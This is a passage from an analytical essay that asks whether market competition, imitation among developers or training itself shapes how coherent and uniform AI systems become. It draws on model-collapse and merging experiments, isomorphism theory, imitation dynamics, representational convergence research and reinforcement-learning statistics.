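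Preserving a particular rare item takes much more data. Keeping a skill that appears in one of every ten thousand real examples takes about ten thousand real examples in every generation, and even then each batch has only a 63% chance of including it. The examples also have to cover the right subject. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and drew all the real data from one of them, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when he drew the same amount evenly from all ten.

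Trained networks behaved roughly as this theory predicts. An image generator trained only on its own images of handwritten digits went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations, but kept all thirty when about 10% of the training data was real. Networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than simple drift would predict, because they kept giving some probability to items missing from their training data.

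Complete collapse is therefore unlikely for commercial models, because their developers can keep old data and add new data. Gilestro cites training pipelines in which over 98% of the data used to align a model was synthetic. Synthetic data can also add something new if a program or an experiment has checked it. The more realistic danger is that many models lose the same uncommon behaviours at once because they learned from the same teacher. A lineage can recover a lost behaviour from another lineage that still has it, but not if every lineage has lost it.

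### Merging models

Developers can combine the abilities of two lineages by merging, which usually means averaging the weights of models that share a base. Gilestro compares this to sexual reproduction, which can combine useful mutations from different individuals in one descendant. In an asexual population, those mutations stay in separate lines, which compete until one is lost.

He tested the idea with specialist models built from one small base, each trained on list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. Merged models answered 65% of all questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist, and only the merged models were competent in all three subjects. On harder tasks with a larger base, a plain average of the specialists scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one raised the score to 50%. Averaging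 dilutes a skill that only one parent has. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin made the same objection to Darwin in 1867, arguing that if offspring are an average of their parents, a rare advantage is halved at every cross.

Gilestro found that repeated merging was worse, in a study of three lineages that each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. When the lineages had to merge with one another every generation, their accuracy held up for three generations and then fell from 65% to 27%. Lineages that never merged reached 80%, and those that could refuse a harmful merge finished at almost the same level. Merging with a stored ancestor from three generations earlier gave 66%, far better than merging with a contemporary from another lineage.

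Conflicting conventions were part of the problem. One skill might require "yes" or "no" as an answer and another "1" or "2" for the same kind of choice, and an averaged model can't follow both. Across 39 pairs of models, the more often two parents disagreed on test questions, the more accuracy their merger tended to lose. The distance between their weights didn't predict the loss. Conflict also didn't explain when the collapse came, since lineages in which the conflicting skills were added only at the end had already begun to fail. The experiment used three training runs and one base model, so other models may not fail at the same point.

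Merging can thus restore an ability that one lineage has lost only if another lineage still has it. It can also produce combinations that neither parent had, but it makes the merged lineages more alike. Other researchers have found that populations of repeatedly merged models stop improving as their members become similar. In terms of the variance in the Price equation, merging uses existing differences and adds few new ones.

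### Researchers who consult the same AI

So far, coherence has been treated as a single quantity that selection can push steadily upward, but designs are rarely that simple. A new memory system might help only when combined with a new training method, so a developer that tests one change at a time would reject both. Losing variety does more harm in such cases, because a uniform population can get stuck on a design that no small change improves.

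*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to study this effect among scientists who share an AI system. The simulation places 100 researchers on an NK landscape, a standard model of problems whose parts depend on one another. Each researcher's approach is a string of N = 20 zeros and ones that stand for beliefs, tools and methods. Each position's contribution to the approach's score also depends on K = 5 other positions, which creates many local peaks, approaches that no single change can improve. Researchers either change one position at random or copy a better approach from someone they are connected to.

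Some communities could also consult an AI. The shared version picked one of the ten best current solutions and suggested its last four positions, regardless of who asked. A personalized version tried all 16 combinations of those positions and recommended the one that worked best with the user's other choices. Researchers adopted a suggestion only if it improved their results. In a mixed community, half the researchers had the personalized version and half had no AI. The team ran every setting 1,000 times.

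When the AI replaced some of the copying between colleagues, the community with the shared version started well but then settled on a worse solution than the others. Its members' approaches also converged faster than those in a community without AI. Personalization prevented this as long as researchers asked for advice fairly rarely. When they used the AI for three-quarters of their social learning, the personalized community also got stuck, and the mixed community did best.

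When the AI replaced the researchers' own exploration, the shared version always came last. Its suggestions stopped fitting what the researchers were doing, so the researchers rejected them, and each rejected suggestion had taken the place of an experiment. The damage therefore came partly from lost search time and partly from lost variety, so a community can stagnate before it becomes completely uniform.

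O'Brien and colleagues built on a 2007 model by Lazer and Friedman, in which frequent copying improved results early and worsened them later. Both studies simulated problem-solving and did not measure real laboratories or coherence. Their relevance to AI depends on how rugged the landscape of designs is. Developers can still reach the best design after variety has gone if each small change improves coherence a little, but if improvement requires several changes at once, a population that has copied one early success may never find them. In the simulation by O'Brien and colleagues, asking the personalized AI more often became beneficial on a more rugged landscape (K = 10), because nearby solutions had less in common and searching several positions at once kept finding improvements.

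### Whether uniformity means that selection has finished

A defender of the competition argument can reply that selection always uses up variation, since the population becomes uniform when the better design wins. Finding that today's AI systems resemble one another would then not count against Hendrycks or Grace, and might even be what they should expect.

The earlier example supports this reply. Half the systems start with coherence 0.2 and half with 0.8, and selection runs with no further changes. After 19 rounds, about 99% of the systems have coherence 0.8, and selection adds only 0.0013 to average coherence per round. That is nearly as slow as in the population with two base models at 0.45 and 0.55. The two populations are hard to tell apart by their remaining variance alone, but selection has raised average coherence from 0.5 to 0.79 in the first and has barely begun in the second.

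Average coherence doesn't show whether selection made AI systems uniform, because nobody knows in advance what average was attainable. To tell, we need to know whether rival variants were tried before they vanished. If developers built both coherent and incoherent agents, gave them tasks on which the difference mattered, and kept the ones that did better, then the uniformity is a result of selection. If everyone adopted one base model because it was the first good one available, the alternatives never competed. Coherence would then be as common as that model's developer happened to make it, and might have spread only because of the model's other strengths.

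The trial also has to measure something other than popularity. In another of Gilestro's simulations, 60 agents searched an NK landscape for 80 generations. When he scored them partly on the true value of their solutions and took steps to preserve diversity, they came close to the best solution and kept their specialists. With the same scoring but without those steps, they settled early on a worse solution. When he scored them only on agreement with one another, they converged on a confident consensus that was wrong.

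Researchers could in principle check what happened among real AI systems. Frank points out that the Price equation can also be used backwards, to calculate fitness from two successive populations and a record of which members descend from which. Family trees of models provide part of that record, but researchers still need a measure of coherence for the models that developers abandoned, including those never released. Selection on coherence, or on something closely tied to it, would be the natural explanation if the abandoned models turned out to be less coherent than the ones people kept, whereas equal coherence would mean that selection on coherence played little part.

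If laboratories arrived at the same design independently, that would also count as evidence, because they would not simply have copied it. Researchers can measure how similar today's models are, but they can't tell from similarity alone whether it came from copying or from independent development.

### New variants keep arriving

A population that has become uniform can become varied again, because developers make mistakes when they copy, fine-tune models for new purposes and try new training methods, and new companies enter the market. Gilestro reports that Hugging Face had more than three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tuned, distilled or merged from a few base models. How much selection can act on these models depends on how much they differ in coherence and on whether their descendants inherit the differences.

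In the example of two base models at 0.45 and 0.55, fine-tuning might spread the systems built on each model around that model's value, with a variance of 0.01. Total variance would then rise from 0.0025 to 0.0125, and the selection term from 0.001 to 0.005. If developers build their next systems on the best fine-tuned ones, the population keeps that gain. But if they go back to the original base models each time, the differences made by fine-tuning disappear, and the second term of the Price equation is −0.004. The population then gains only 0.001, the same as without fine-tuning, because only selection between the two base models has a lasting effect, even if the market contains millions of variants.

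Selection can also continue without producing progress if copying mistakes cancel its gains. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes a balance in which selection improves a trait while faulty transmission degrades it. At that balance the two terms of the Price equation cancel, so the variance equals the average fitness-weighted loss divided by the slope. If copying and retraining lower coherence by 0.01 per round on average, with a slope of 0.5 and an average fitness of 1.25, the balance requires a variance of 0.0125 / 0.5 = 0.025. Selection then adds 0.01 to average coherence each round, and mistakes remove the same amount. Developers would keep dropping incoherent systems, but average coherence would stay the same.

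On this view, new base models matter more than new fine-tunes because many later systems inherit the changes a new base model introduces. A new base model restarts selection if it differs from its rivals in coherence and developers can still choose between them. If one laboratory makes a new model and the others distil it before customers have compared it with other models, its coherence spreads without having been tested.

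## The view that developers copy apparent success, faults included

Developers who copy a rival's design before anyone has properly compared it with alternatives must judge it by what they can see, such as test scores, revenue and reputation. An incoherent design could then become standard because the company behind it did well for other reasons.

### Why organizations grow alike

The idea comes from sociology. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organizations in the same field are so similar. Their definition of a field includes organizations that make similar products, along with their suppliers, customers and regulators. Max Weber, whose image of the iron cage they borrowed, thought bureaucracy spread because it was efficient. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the pressure to organize in the same way now came more from the state and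 the professions than from the market.

They called this growing similarity isomorphism and described three mechanisms behind it. Coercive isomorphism results from pressure from governments, public expectations and the other organizations an organization depends on. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organizations that don't know what will work model themselves on others that seem successful or legitimate. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, because people with the same training bring the same ideas about how to do the job to each new employer.

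*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes how WNET, a public television station in New York, came under all three pressures during severe budget cuts. The station depended on government money, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Management consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure that would seem modern. Such consultants take the same few models from client to client, and WNET came to look like any other broadcaster.

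Competition can also make organizations alike, because those that don't suit their environment fail and the survivors resemble one another. This is called competitive isomorphism, and the forecast that AI systems will be coherent relies on a process of this kind. DiMaggio and Powell expected coercive, mimetic and normative pressures to make organizations alike even without evidence that this makes them more efficient. They thought that when conforming does help an organization, it is often because others reward it for resembling its peers.

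Powell (2023), in the lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, summarized the theory and stated where it applies. Where competition is fierce and selection for performance is intense, competition is enough to explain why organizations in the same niche become similar. Elsewhere, organizations in a well-structured field may still grow alike if they face the same regulation, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if professional groups are active among them. Whether AI developers copy one another's faults therefore depends partly on how strictly the market judges their systems.

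### Whether the theory fits AI developers

In two hypotheses about mimetic isomorphism, DiMaggio and Powell proposed that an organization will model itself more closely on others it perceives as successful when it is unsure which means lead to which ends, or when its own goals are ambiguous. They wrote decades before today's AI industry existed, so applying these hypotheses to it is an inference.

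AI development seems to fit both conditions. Engineers often can't predict which change to a training method will improve a model, and they may be unable to explain an improvement afterward. The goals are also hard to define. A team building a general assistant has to decide what "helpful" means and how much caution or initiative users want, whereas a chess program can be judged by its wins. A developer that can't measure what it is aiming for can imitate a popular rival instead.

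DiMaggio and Powell also predicted that a field will converge faster when it has fewer visible examples to copy. This probably applies to the largest AI systems, since only a few laboratories build them and most of the industry watches the same few. A smaller developer can choose from many more research papers than commercial successes.

The conditions for coercive and normative isomorphism are also present in AI development. DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to converge when they depend on the same source of vital resources, deal often with the state, hire by academic credentials or take part in the same professional associations. AI laboratories buy computing power from a few suppliers and recruit researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences. These pressures can produce similar systems even if no laboratory tries to copy another, so similarity alone is not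 evidence of mimetic isomorphism.

The most doubtful condition is that selection for performance must be weak. AI companies compete hard for customers, who can often compare two models on the same task within minutes. But investors can support an unprofitable company for years, and customers compare only what they can notice. Selection could therefore be intense for one trait and weak for another in the same product. A model whose code fails to run will lose users quickly, but few users would notice an agent making slightly inconsistent purchases over a year. DiMaggio and Powell's theory would then explain the spread of such purchasing habits better than the spread of coding ability.

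The clearest direct application to AI is Johnson's *The Responsible AI Cage*, which concerns company policy. Johnson argues that organizations publish ethics principles and set up advisory boards to show that they belong among the companies that take AI seriously. It seems to him that whether the documents change any decisions matters less to these organizations, though he calls this impression anecdotal. His argument makes it plausible that AI companies copy for legitimacy, but it concerns principles, which are easy to copy and hard to test, and it is easier to detect when an architecture makes a model worse.

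The theory also allows differences between organizations to survive. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that convergence matters more than divergence, and he argues that the same mechanisms can make organizations less alike. Powell, in his lecture, raises the related question of whom organizations compare themselves with. If some AI developers model themselves on a research laboratory and others on a consumer software company, imitation could produce two distinct groups instead of a uniform industry.

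### What imitators follow

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1996), a working paper that Haunschild and Anne Miner published as an article the next year, distinguishes three ways organizations choose what to copy. In frequency imitation, they copy practices that are already common. In trait imitation, they copy organizations with certain features, such as size or prestige. In outcome imitation, they copy practices that appear to have worked for others.

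A developer might adopt an architecture because most laboratories use it, because a famous laboratory uses it, or because a model built with it just topped a ranking. Only the third kind of copying, outcome imitation, responds to results, and even then the developer sees how the whole product performed and has to guess which part was responsible. The process behind the replicator equation is a strict form of outcome imitation in which developers copy in proportion to differences in payoff.

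Haunschild and Miner found all three modes of imitation, operating independently, in firms' choices of investment bankers. Firms imitated on the basis of outcomes only when those outcomes were highly salient. Uncertainty made firms more likely to copy common choices. Its effect on outcome imitation is less clear, because the working paper reported none, while the abstract of the published version reports an effect on some of it. If the same pattern held for AI, developers would rely more on popularity when they knew less about which design was better.

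Size and status can mislead an imitator even if they are signs of real merit. *Follow the leader (or not)*, a study of how chief executives influence imitation, lists large size, high status and high performance among the attributes that earlier research found to make a firm worth emulating. But a large laboratory's model may be better because the laboratory spent a hundred times as much on computing power. A small company that copies the architecture doesn't get that advantage, and the design may work well only at a scale the company can't afford.

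### Luck

Suppose each developer's results are the sum of its skill and its luck, which are unrelated and vary equally around an average of zero. If one unit is the standard deviation of skill, or roughly its typical distance from the average, then results have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41 units.

If results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.41, the best of ten developers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. Skill and luck contribute equally to the variation, so each accounts for about 1.1 of the leader's advantage. A rival that copied the leader's skill perfectly could expect half of that advantage.

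The most skilled of the ten developers has a skill of 1.54 on average, compared with the leader's 1.1, so the leader is often a different developer. If luck varies twice as much as skill, the leader's results rise to 3.4 above average but only 0.7 of that is skill, so the leader looks more impressive even though it is less worth copying.

Luck of this kind makes imitation less effective, but imitation still helps, because a skill of 0.7 is better than average. Luck does more damage when some designs are riskier than others, as in the earlier example of a safe and a risky design, because too many risky designs then reach the top of a ranking.

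People also tend to mistake luck for good or bad judgment. In an interview (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004), the organization researcher Jerker Denrell observed that people call the same kind of decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. He added that random events beyond managers' control influence any firm's performance. Similarly, if an AI company released a product just as public interest surged, people could credit its training method for the product's success.

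### Failures that nobody sees

Denrell was mainly concerned with the failures that imitators never observe. Today's organizations are the survivors of a larger population, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Anyone who looks for the causes of success in this sample sees too few failures. In a 2003 article, Denrell showed that risky practices can then seem to improve performance even if they don't.

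An imaginary market shows how large the error can be. A hundred companies let AI agents spend money without human approval, and another hundred require approval. Every company that requires approval earns 5. Of those that don't, 40 earn 10 and 60 lose everything and close.

| Practice | Companies at the start | Survivors | Average earnings of survivors | Average earnings of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
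| Approval required | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| No approval | 100 | 40 | 10 | 4 |

A newcomer that surveys only the companies still in business will conclude that dropping approval doubles earnings, although it lowers them on average. Even if its arithmetic is correct, the newcomer could copy the worse practice because it doesn't know about the 60 companies that closed.

AI developers also face a version of this problem in the laboratory. They announce finished models and have less reason to describe training runs that went wrong, so a method that fails two times in three can look reliable to outsiders. A published account of failed attempts would help imitators more than another account of a success. Even complete records would not fully explain why methods succeed or fail, because performance data, as Denrell acknowledges, are noisy and contain too many variables for anyone to isolate clear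 causes.

### Traits that hitchhike

A hitchhiking trait spreads because developers copy it along with something useful. Biologists use the same term for a gene that becomes common because it lies close to a beneficial one on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both. Developers who adopt a base model have even less chance of separating the hitchhiking trait from the useful one, because they take all the model's weights at once.

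Chance can link success to a useless trait, and the link is likely to be strong when there are few lineages. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1. Across n unrelated lineages, the correlation between success and a trait that has nothing to do with it averages zero, but its standard deviation is

1/√(n − 1).

The typical chance correlation between a useless trait and success is 0.58 among four lineages and 0.10 among 101. With only four lineages, a useless trait can easily show a correlation that would suggest an important cause to most people.

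When developers copy successful lineages, the Price equation gives the change in a useless trait's average due to selection as Cov(w, z)/w̄, the covariance of fitness and the trait divided by average fitness. The covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If the standard deviation of fitness is half its average, a chance correlation of 0.58 raises the trait's average by 0.29 of the trait's standard deviation in one round, while a correlation of 0.10 raises it by only 0.05. Negative correlations are equally likely, so the trait may just as easily become rarer, but in a market with few lineages its average will rarely stay the same.

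Fine-tuning more models from the same base models adds few independent comparisons for a trait that they all inherit unchanged. For example, ten thousand models fine-tuned from four base models provide only about four.

With only a few lineages to compare, an engineer can also misidentify why the best systems succeed. A useless trait found in two of four lineages has a one-in-six chance of belonging to exactly the two most successful, because there are six possible pairs. If the engineer examines 20 such traits, all unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one fits perfectly and suggests a false explanation is 1 − (5/6)^20, or about 97%. Rivals may then copy that trait deliberately.

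A hitchhiking trait can be harmful. If one design gains 0.3 from better training data and loses 0.1 because its agents make inconsistent choices, it beats a rival with neither feature by 0.2. In the replicator equation, its share grows from half the market to 99% in about 23 periods, and the inconsistency spreads just as fast as the better data. Once every system has the fault, selection can act against it only after someone builds a version that keeps the data and removes the fault.

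Developers copy more unwanted traits when they fine-tune a rival's weights than when they borrow one published technique. Distillation can also pass on traits that a reader of the training data would not notice.

### How imitation can keep a worse design

In the replicator equation, a strictly dominated design always dies out if somebody uses the design that dominates it at the start. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, show that this result depends on how people imitate. They split imitation into choosing a candidate to consider and then deciding whether to adopt it. In the standard model, a design's chance of being the candidate equals its share of the population. If people look at several others before choosing a candidate, a common design's chance may be higher or lower than its share.

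One example is majority-following, in which a developer looks at several others and considers whichever design most of them use. In another, called confirmation bias, a developer looks at several others and keeps its own design if even one of them uses it too.

Confirmation bias can have a large effect. Suppose 80% of developers use the worse of two designs, and each developer looks at three others and considers switching only if all three use the other design. A user of the worse design then considers switching with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%, and a user of the better design with a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. Even though the worse design has four times as many users, 16 times as many developers consider leaving the better design as consider leaving the worse one. The better design keeps its share only if developers considering it are at least 16 times as likely to adopt it as those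 considering the worse one are to adopt that.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat studied two designs with slightly different payoffs, where developers sometimes switch even to the one with the lower payoff. They proved that if developers tend to consider common designs when deciding whether to switch, the worse design takes over completely once it starts with a large enough majority. That majority can be arbitrarily close to half if the payoff gap is small enough.

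Adding a conformity term to the replicator equation gives a simple illustration. Let y be the share of the worse design and x = 1 − y the share of the better one. The better design has a payoff advantage of 0.1 per period, but developers are also drawn toward the more common design with a strength of 0.5 times the difference in shares:

d/dt ln(y/x) = 0.5(y − x) − 0.1.

The two forces balance when y − x = 0.2, which is when the worse design has 60% of the market. The worse design dies out if its share is below that and takes over if its share is above it. At 70%, it gains on the better design as fast as the better design would gain on it if the market were evenly split.

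A new design used by only one developer in a thousand needs a payoff advantage of about 0.5 to grow at all, five times the advantage in the example. If the pull of popularity is weaker than the payoff gap, which in the example means a strength below 0.1, the better design wins from any starting share.

Developers can have good reasons to prefer common designs. A widely used architecture attracts software tools, specialized chips and engineers who know how to work with it, so it may be the better choice for each developer as long as others use it. The industry could still be stuck with a design that everyone would be better off abandoning together. Better information about test results wouldn't change anyone's decision in that case, because part of the design's value to each developer comes from its popularity.

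Imitation can also favour rare designs. Mertikopoulos and Viossat describe people who try again if they meet someone with their own strategy. Suppose they try at most twice and adopt a different strategy, if they find one, with a probability proportional to its payoff. The worse of two strategies then survives if its payoff is more than half the other's. It ends up with a fifth of the population if its payoff is two-thirds of the better one, and a third if its payoff is four-fifths.

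This result partly counts against the competition argument, because selection doesn't remove the worse design even though the difference in payoff is large. It also partly supports the argument, since developers who seek out unusual rivals preserve variation, including rare designs that might turn out to be better.

### Testing before adopting

One objection is that AI developers test what they copy. A laboratory can train one small model with a borrowed technique and another without it, then drop the technique if it doesn't help. It doesn't have to trust a rival's reputation, and it won't mistake the rival's luck for evidence that the technique works.

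The mathematics partly supports this reply. Mertikopoulos and Viossat note that when there are only two designs and people switch only to one with a higher payoff, the worse design dies out, however people choose whom to look at. If developers can compare designs reliably, the 60% threshold in the conformity example therefore disappears, because no developer would leave the better design.

When there are more designs to choose from, an inferior one can survive even if developers copy only designs that do better than their own. Mertikopoulos and Viossat simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of scissors that always earns slightly less than scissors does. The most common strategy keeps changing, so the twin repeatedly earns more than the strategy many players are using. Those players have good reason to switch to it, because they are comparing it with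 their current strategy and not necessarily with scissors. If imitation also favours rare or common strategies, the twin can survive indefinitely.

Tests of AI models are best at catching faults that appear quickly, affect a score the laboratory already tracks and belong to a part it can remove. A borrowed training technique that makes a model worse at arithmetic meets all three conditions. In this case, the laboratory can also test whether a trait copied alongside a rival's useful technique contributes to the benefit, by adopting the technique alone and seeing whether the benefit remains.

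Small faults are harder to detect. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks with the original design and 58% with a borrowed one. A laboratory would need to test each design on about 4,800 independent tasks before the gap reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even a large test can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of showing it.

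A company that compares two fine-tuned versions of the same base model also can't detect a flaw that both inherited equally, because the flaw affects both results in the same way. To measure its effect, the company would need a similar base model without the flaw, and training one may cost far more than the company can spend. Comparing models from different lineages doesn't isolate the flaw either, because those models differ in many other ways.

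Shared tests create a similar problem. If all laboratories judge designs by the same benchmark, a technique that raises the score will pass every laboratory's test, even at those whose customers need something else. The fault will then look like an improvement that several laboratories have confirmed independently. Their results count as separate evidence only to the extent that their tests differ.

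A laboratory may also keep a design that its own tests show performs worse than an alternative. If investors expect a certain architecture, or buyers feel safer with a well-known base model, dropping it could cost the laboratory more than the fault does. DiMaggio and Powell's point that organizations are rewarded for resembling one another applies directly here, because the laboratory knows that the design's advantage is social.

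Tests that score each task separately will often miss incoherence. A developer could catch an agent that trades in circles by giving it a budget to spend over a simulated year, then checking whether any sequence of trades left it with the same goods but less money. That test would be slower and more expensive than a list of short questions, and a developer has little reason to pay for it until customers can see the wasted money.

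## The view that training matters more than competition between developers

A laboratory that copied nobody might still build a system much like its rivals', because it would train on similar data and reward similar answers. People who think training matters more than competition can therefore argue that AI systems grow alike because they learn about the same world, regardless of who copies whom. They can also argue that most of the pressure toward coherence acts during training, when a program compares millions of a model's outputs before any customer sees one. If both claims are right, knowing who imitates whom would not help much in predicting how coherent AI systems will become.

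### Learning the same world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name compares the models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of objects, with pictures and sentences as the shadows.

A network represents each input as a list of numbers. The numbers in two networks have no common meaning, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture they took its k nearest neighbours according to the vision model, took the k nearest neighbours of its caption according to the language model, and measured the overlap:

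mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of captioned pictures, and N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical for every item. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores when compared with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled one another more.

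The agreement between pictures and captions reached only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten per item. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n pictures, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

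They suggested several causes, none of which requires one developer to look at another's work. Each additional task a model does rules out some ways of representing the data. A larger model is more likely to find the best of those that remain. Neural networks also tend toward simple solutions, which may keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

Convergence is weaker evidence when models learned from the same data, because they may only share its quirks, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains. Agreement between a vision model and a language model is harder to dismiss, but the computer scientist Alexei Efros objected that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, and that most data is harder to translate. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the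 agreement, which fits his objection.

Competing language models probably learn from much of the same text, so their similarity is the weaker kind of evidence. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware may make models more similar. These social causes resemble the ones DiMaggio and Powell described.

### How much of the agreement is an effect of size

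Larger models can score as more similar even if they have learned nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When a layer has many neurons and researchers compare only a few examples, some measures show a similarity even between sets of random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

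To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. This gave them a threshold that unrelated data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

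The correction removed much of the trend for measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. For linear CKA, one such measure, the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But for mKNN, the measure Huh and colleagues mainly used, it stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, though not on how far apart they are. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where Brbić works, describes the apparent convergence as misleading. The paper itself describes its result more mildly, as one that "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

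In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the agreement is only local. They connected all the examples in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models had in common. This agreement also grew with model capacity after Gröger and colleagues' correction, but it weakened when the links had to have similar lengths as well.

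Measured agreement between models also depends on the number of examples. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between image and text models drops when the comparison set grows from 1,024 items to millions, while agreement between models of the same kind stays stable. But ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of a thousand items and the nearest 0.001% of a million, so the larger set is a much stricter test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the drop to this effect, and *Back into Plato's Cave* also found that agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the set.

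The hypothesis therefore still holds in a modest form, in which more capable models agree more about which things are similar. This makes similarity between models poor evidence of copying. It is also poor evidence of coherence, because these measures test how models organize information, not what they would choose. A language model that accurately learns how people make decisions will also learn their inconsistencies.

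### Designs invented more than once

Engineers may also arrive at the same designs independently. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 architectural traits that different research groups invented three to five times. Attention, gating (controlling how much information passes through part of a network) and normalization (keeping the numbers inside a network within a stable range) were each invented five times. When Spiro counted only inventions from different fields with no authors in common, each of these three still had four separate origins.

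The argument that copying uses up variation is weaker if engineers keep reinventing good designs. In the replicator equation, a design with no users never returns, but with reinvention the loss would be temporary. For example, the field would still have had the attention mechanism if one of its inventors had given up.

Spiro calls his counts upper bounds because AI researchers read one another's papers and may have drawn on earlier work for inventions that appear separate. The list also includes only traits that were invented at least three times. Without knowing how many useful traits were invented only once, or how many nobody has thought of yet, we can't tell whether useful traits are usually invented more than once.

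Spiro is an independent researcher working alone, and the rest of his evidence is weaker. He compiled 935 experiments in which researchers removed or changed one part of a model and measured the effect. A language model, Claude Sonnet, extracted 795 of them from papers, and Spiro collected the other 140 by hand. Among the 568 experiments that removed a whole part, performance got worse in 68%, hardly changed in 19% and improved in 13%. All the improvements come from the experiments that Claude Sonnet extracted. The results are therefore only weak evidence that about a third of the parts tested contributed nothing, which would fit the idea that useless traits spread with successful designs.

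He also claims that these effects are distributed like the effects of mutations in living organisms. For most of the organisms, he had access only to published summaries and generated artificial samples from them, so he was partly comparing AI data with his own reconstructions. These problems don't affect the list of repeated inventions, but they are a reason not to rely on his broader claim that AI and biology follow the same statistical laws.

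### Selection inside a training run

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such run in enough detail to count the comparisons between answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an existing base model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded it for correct answers and for following a set format.

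At each step the model gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps:

16 × 32 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 answers.

Training took about 198 hours on 512 processors, during which the program graded more than seven answers a second. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training compared each answer with the other 15 answers to the same question. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

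A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose four of sixteen answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

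Customers make far fewer comparisons. Suppose they judge a dozen developers' systems every three months, or 48 a year. They would have judged about one during the 198 hours of this run, and would need about 111,000 years to judge 5.3 million. Spiro puts the number of major research groups at about 20. Even if all of them competed for the same customers, those customers would still need 67,000 years.

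These numbers overstate the difference, because a customer's decision can reflect months of use, while a reward is based on one answer to one question. But even if one customer's judgment counted as much as a thousand scored answers, the run would still have applied more selection in eight days than the market does in a century.

Training also produces its own variation, since the model can answer the same question in many ways, but this variation can run out too. If the model gives 16 answers to a question and all earn the same reward, it learns nothing from that question. If the reward depends only on correctness, a model that is right half the time will almost always give a mixture of right and wrong answers, but one that is right 99% of the time will do so for only about 15% of questions (1 − 0.99^16 − 0.01^16). A developer can restore the variation by setting harder questions, without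 waiting for a competitor to build a different model.

Dalla Riva would call all this development rather than selection, but either way, training has determined much of how a model behaves before customers can choose or reject it.

A defender of the competition argument could reply that customers still decide which training methods survive. A developer whose rewards produce wasteful agents may lose business and change those rewards. One such change then affects millions of comparisons in the next training run, so a slow market could have large effects. Developers also copy training methods from one another. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo mirrored DeepSeek's recipe for R1. If the three companies' models behave alike, training is the immediate cause, but imitation helps explain why the training was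 similar.

Training can change a model much faster than the market can because it involves many more comparisons. Whether that change makes the model more coherent depends on what the developer rewards.

### What the reward leaves out

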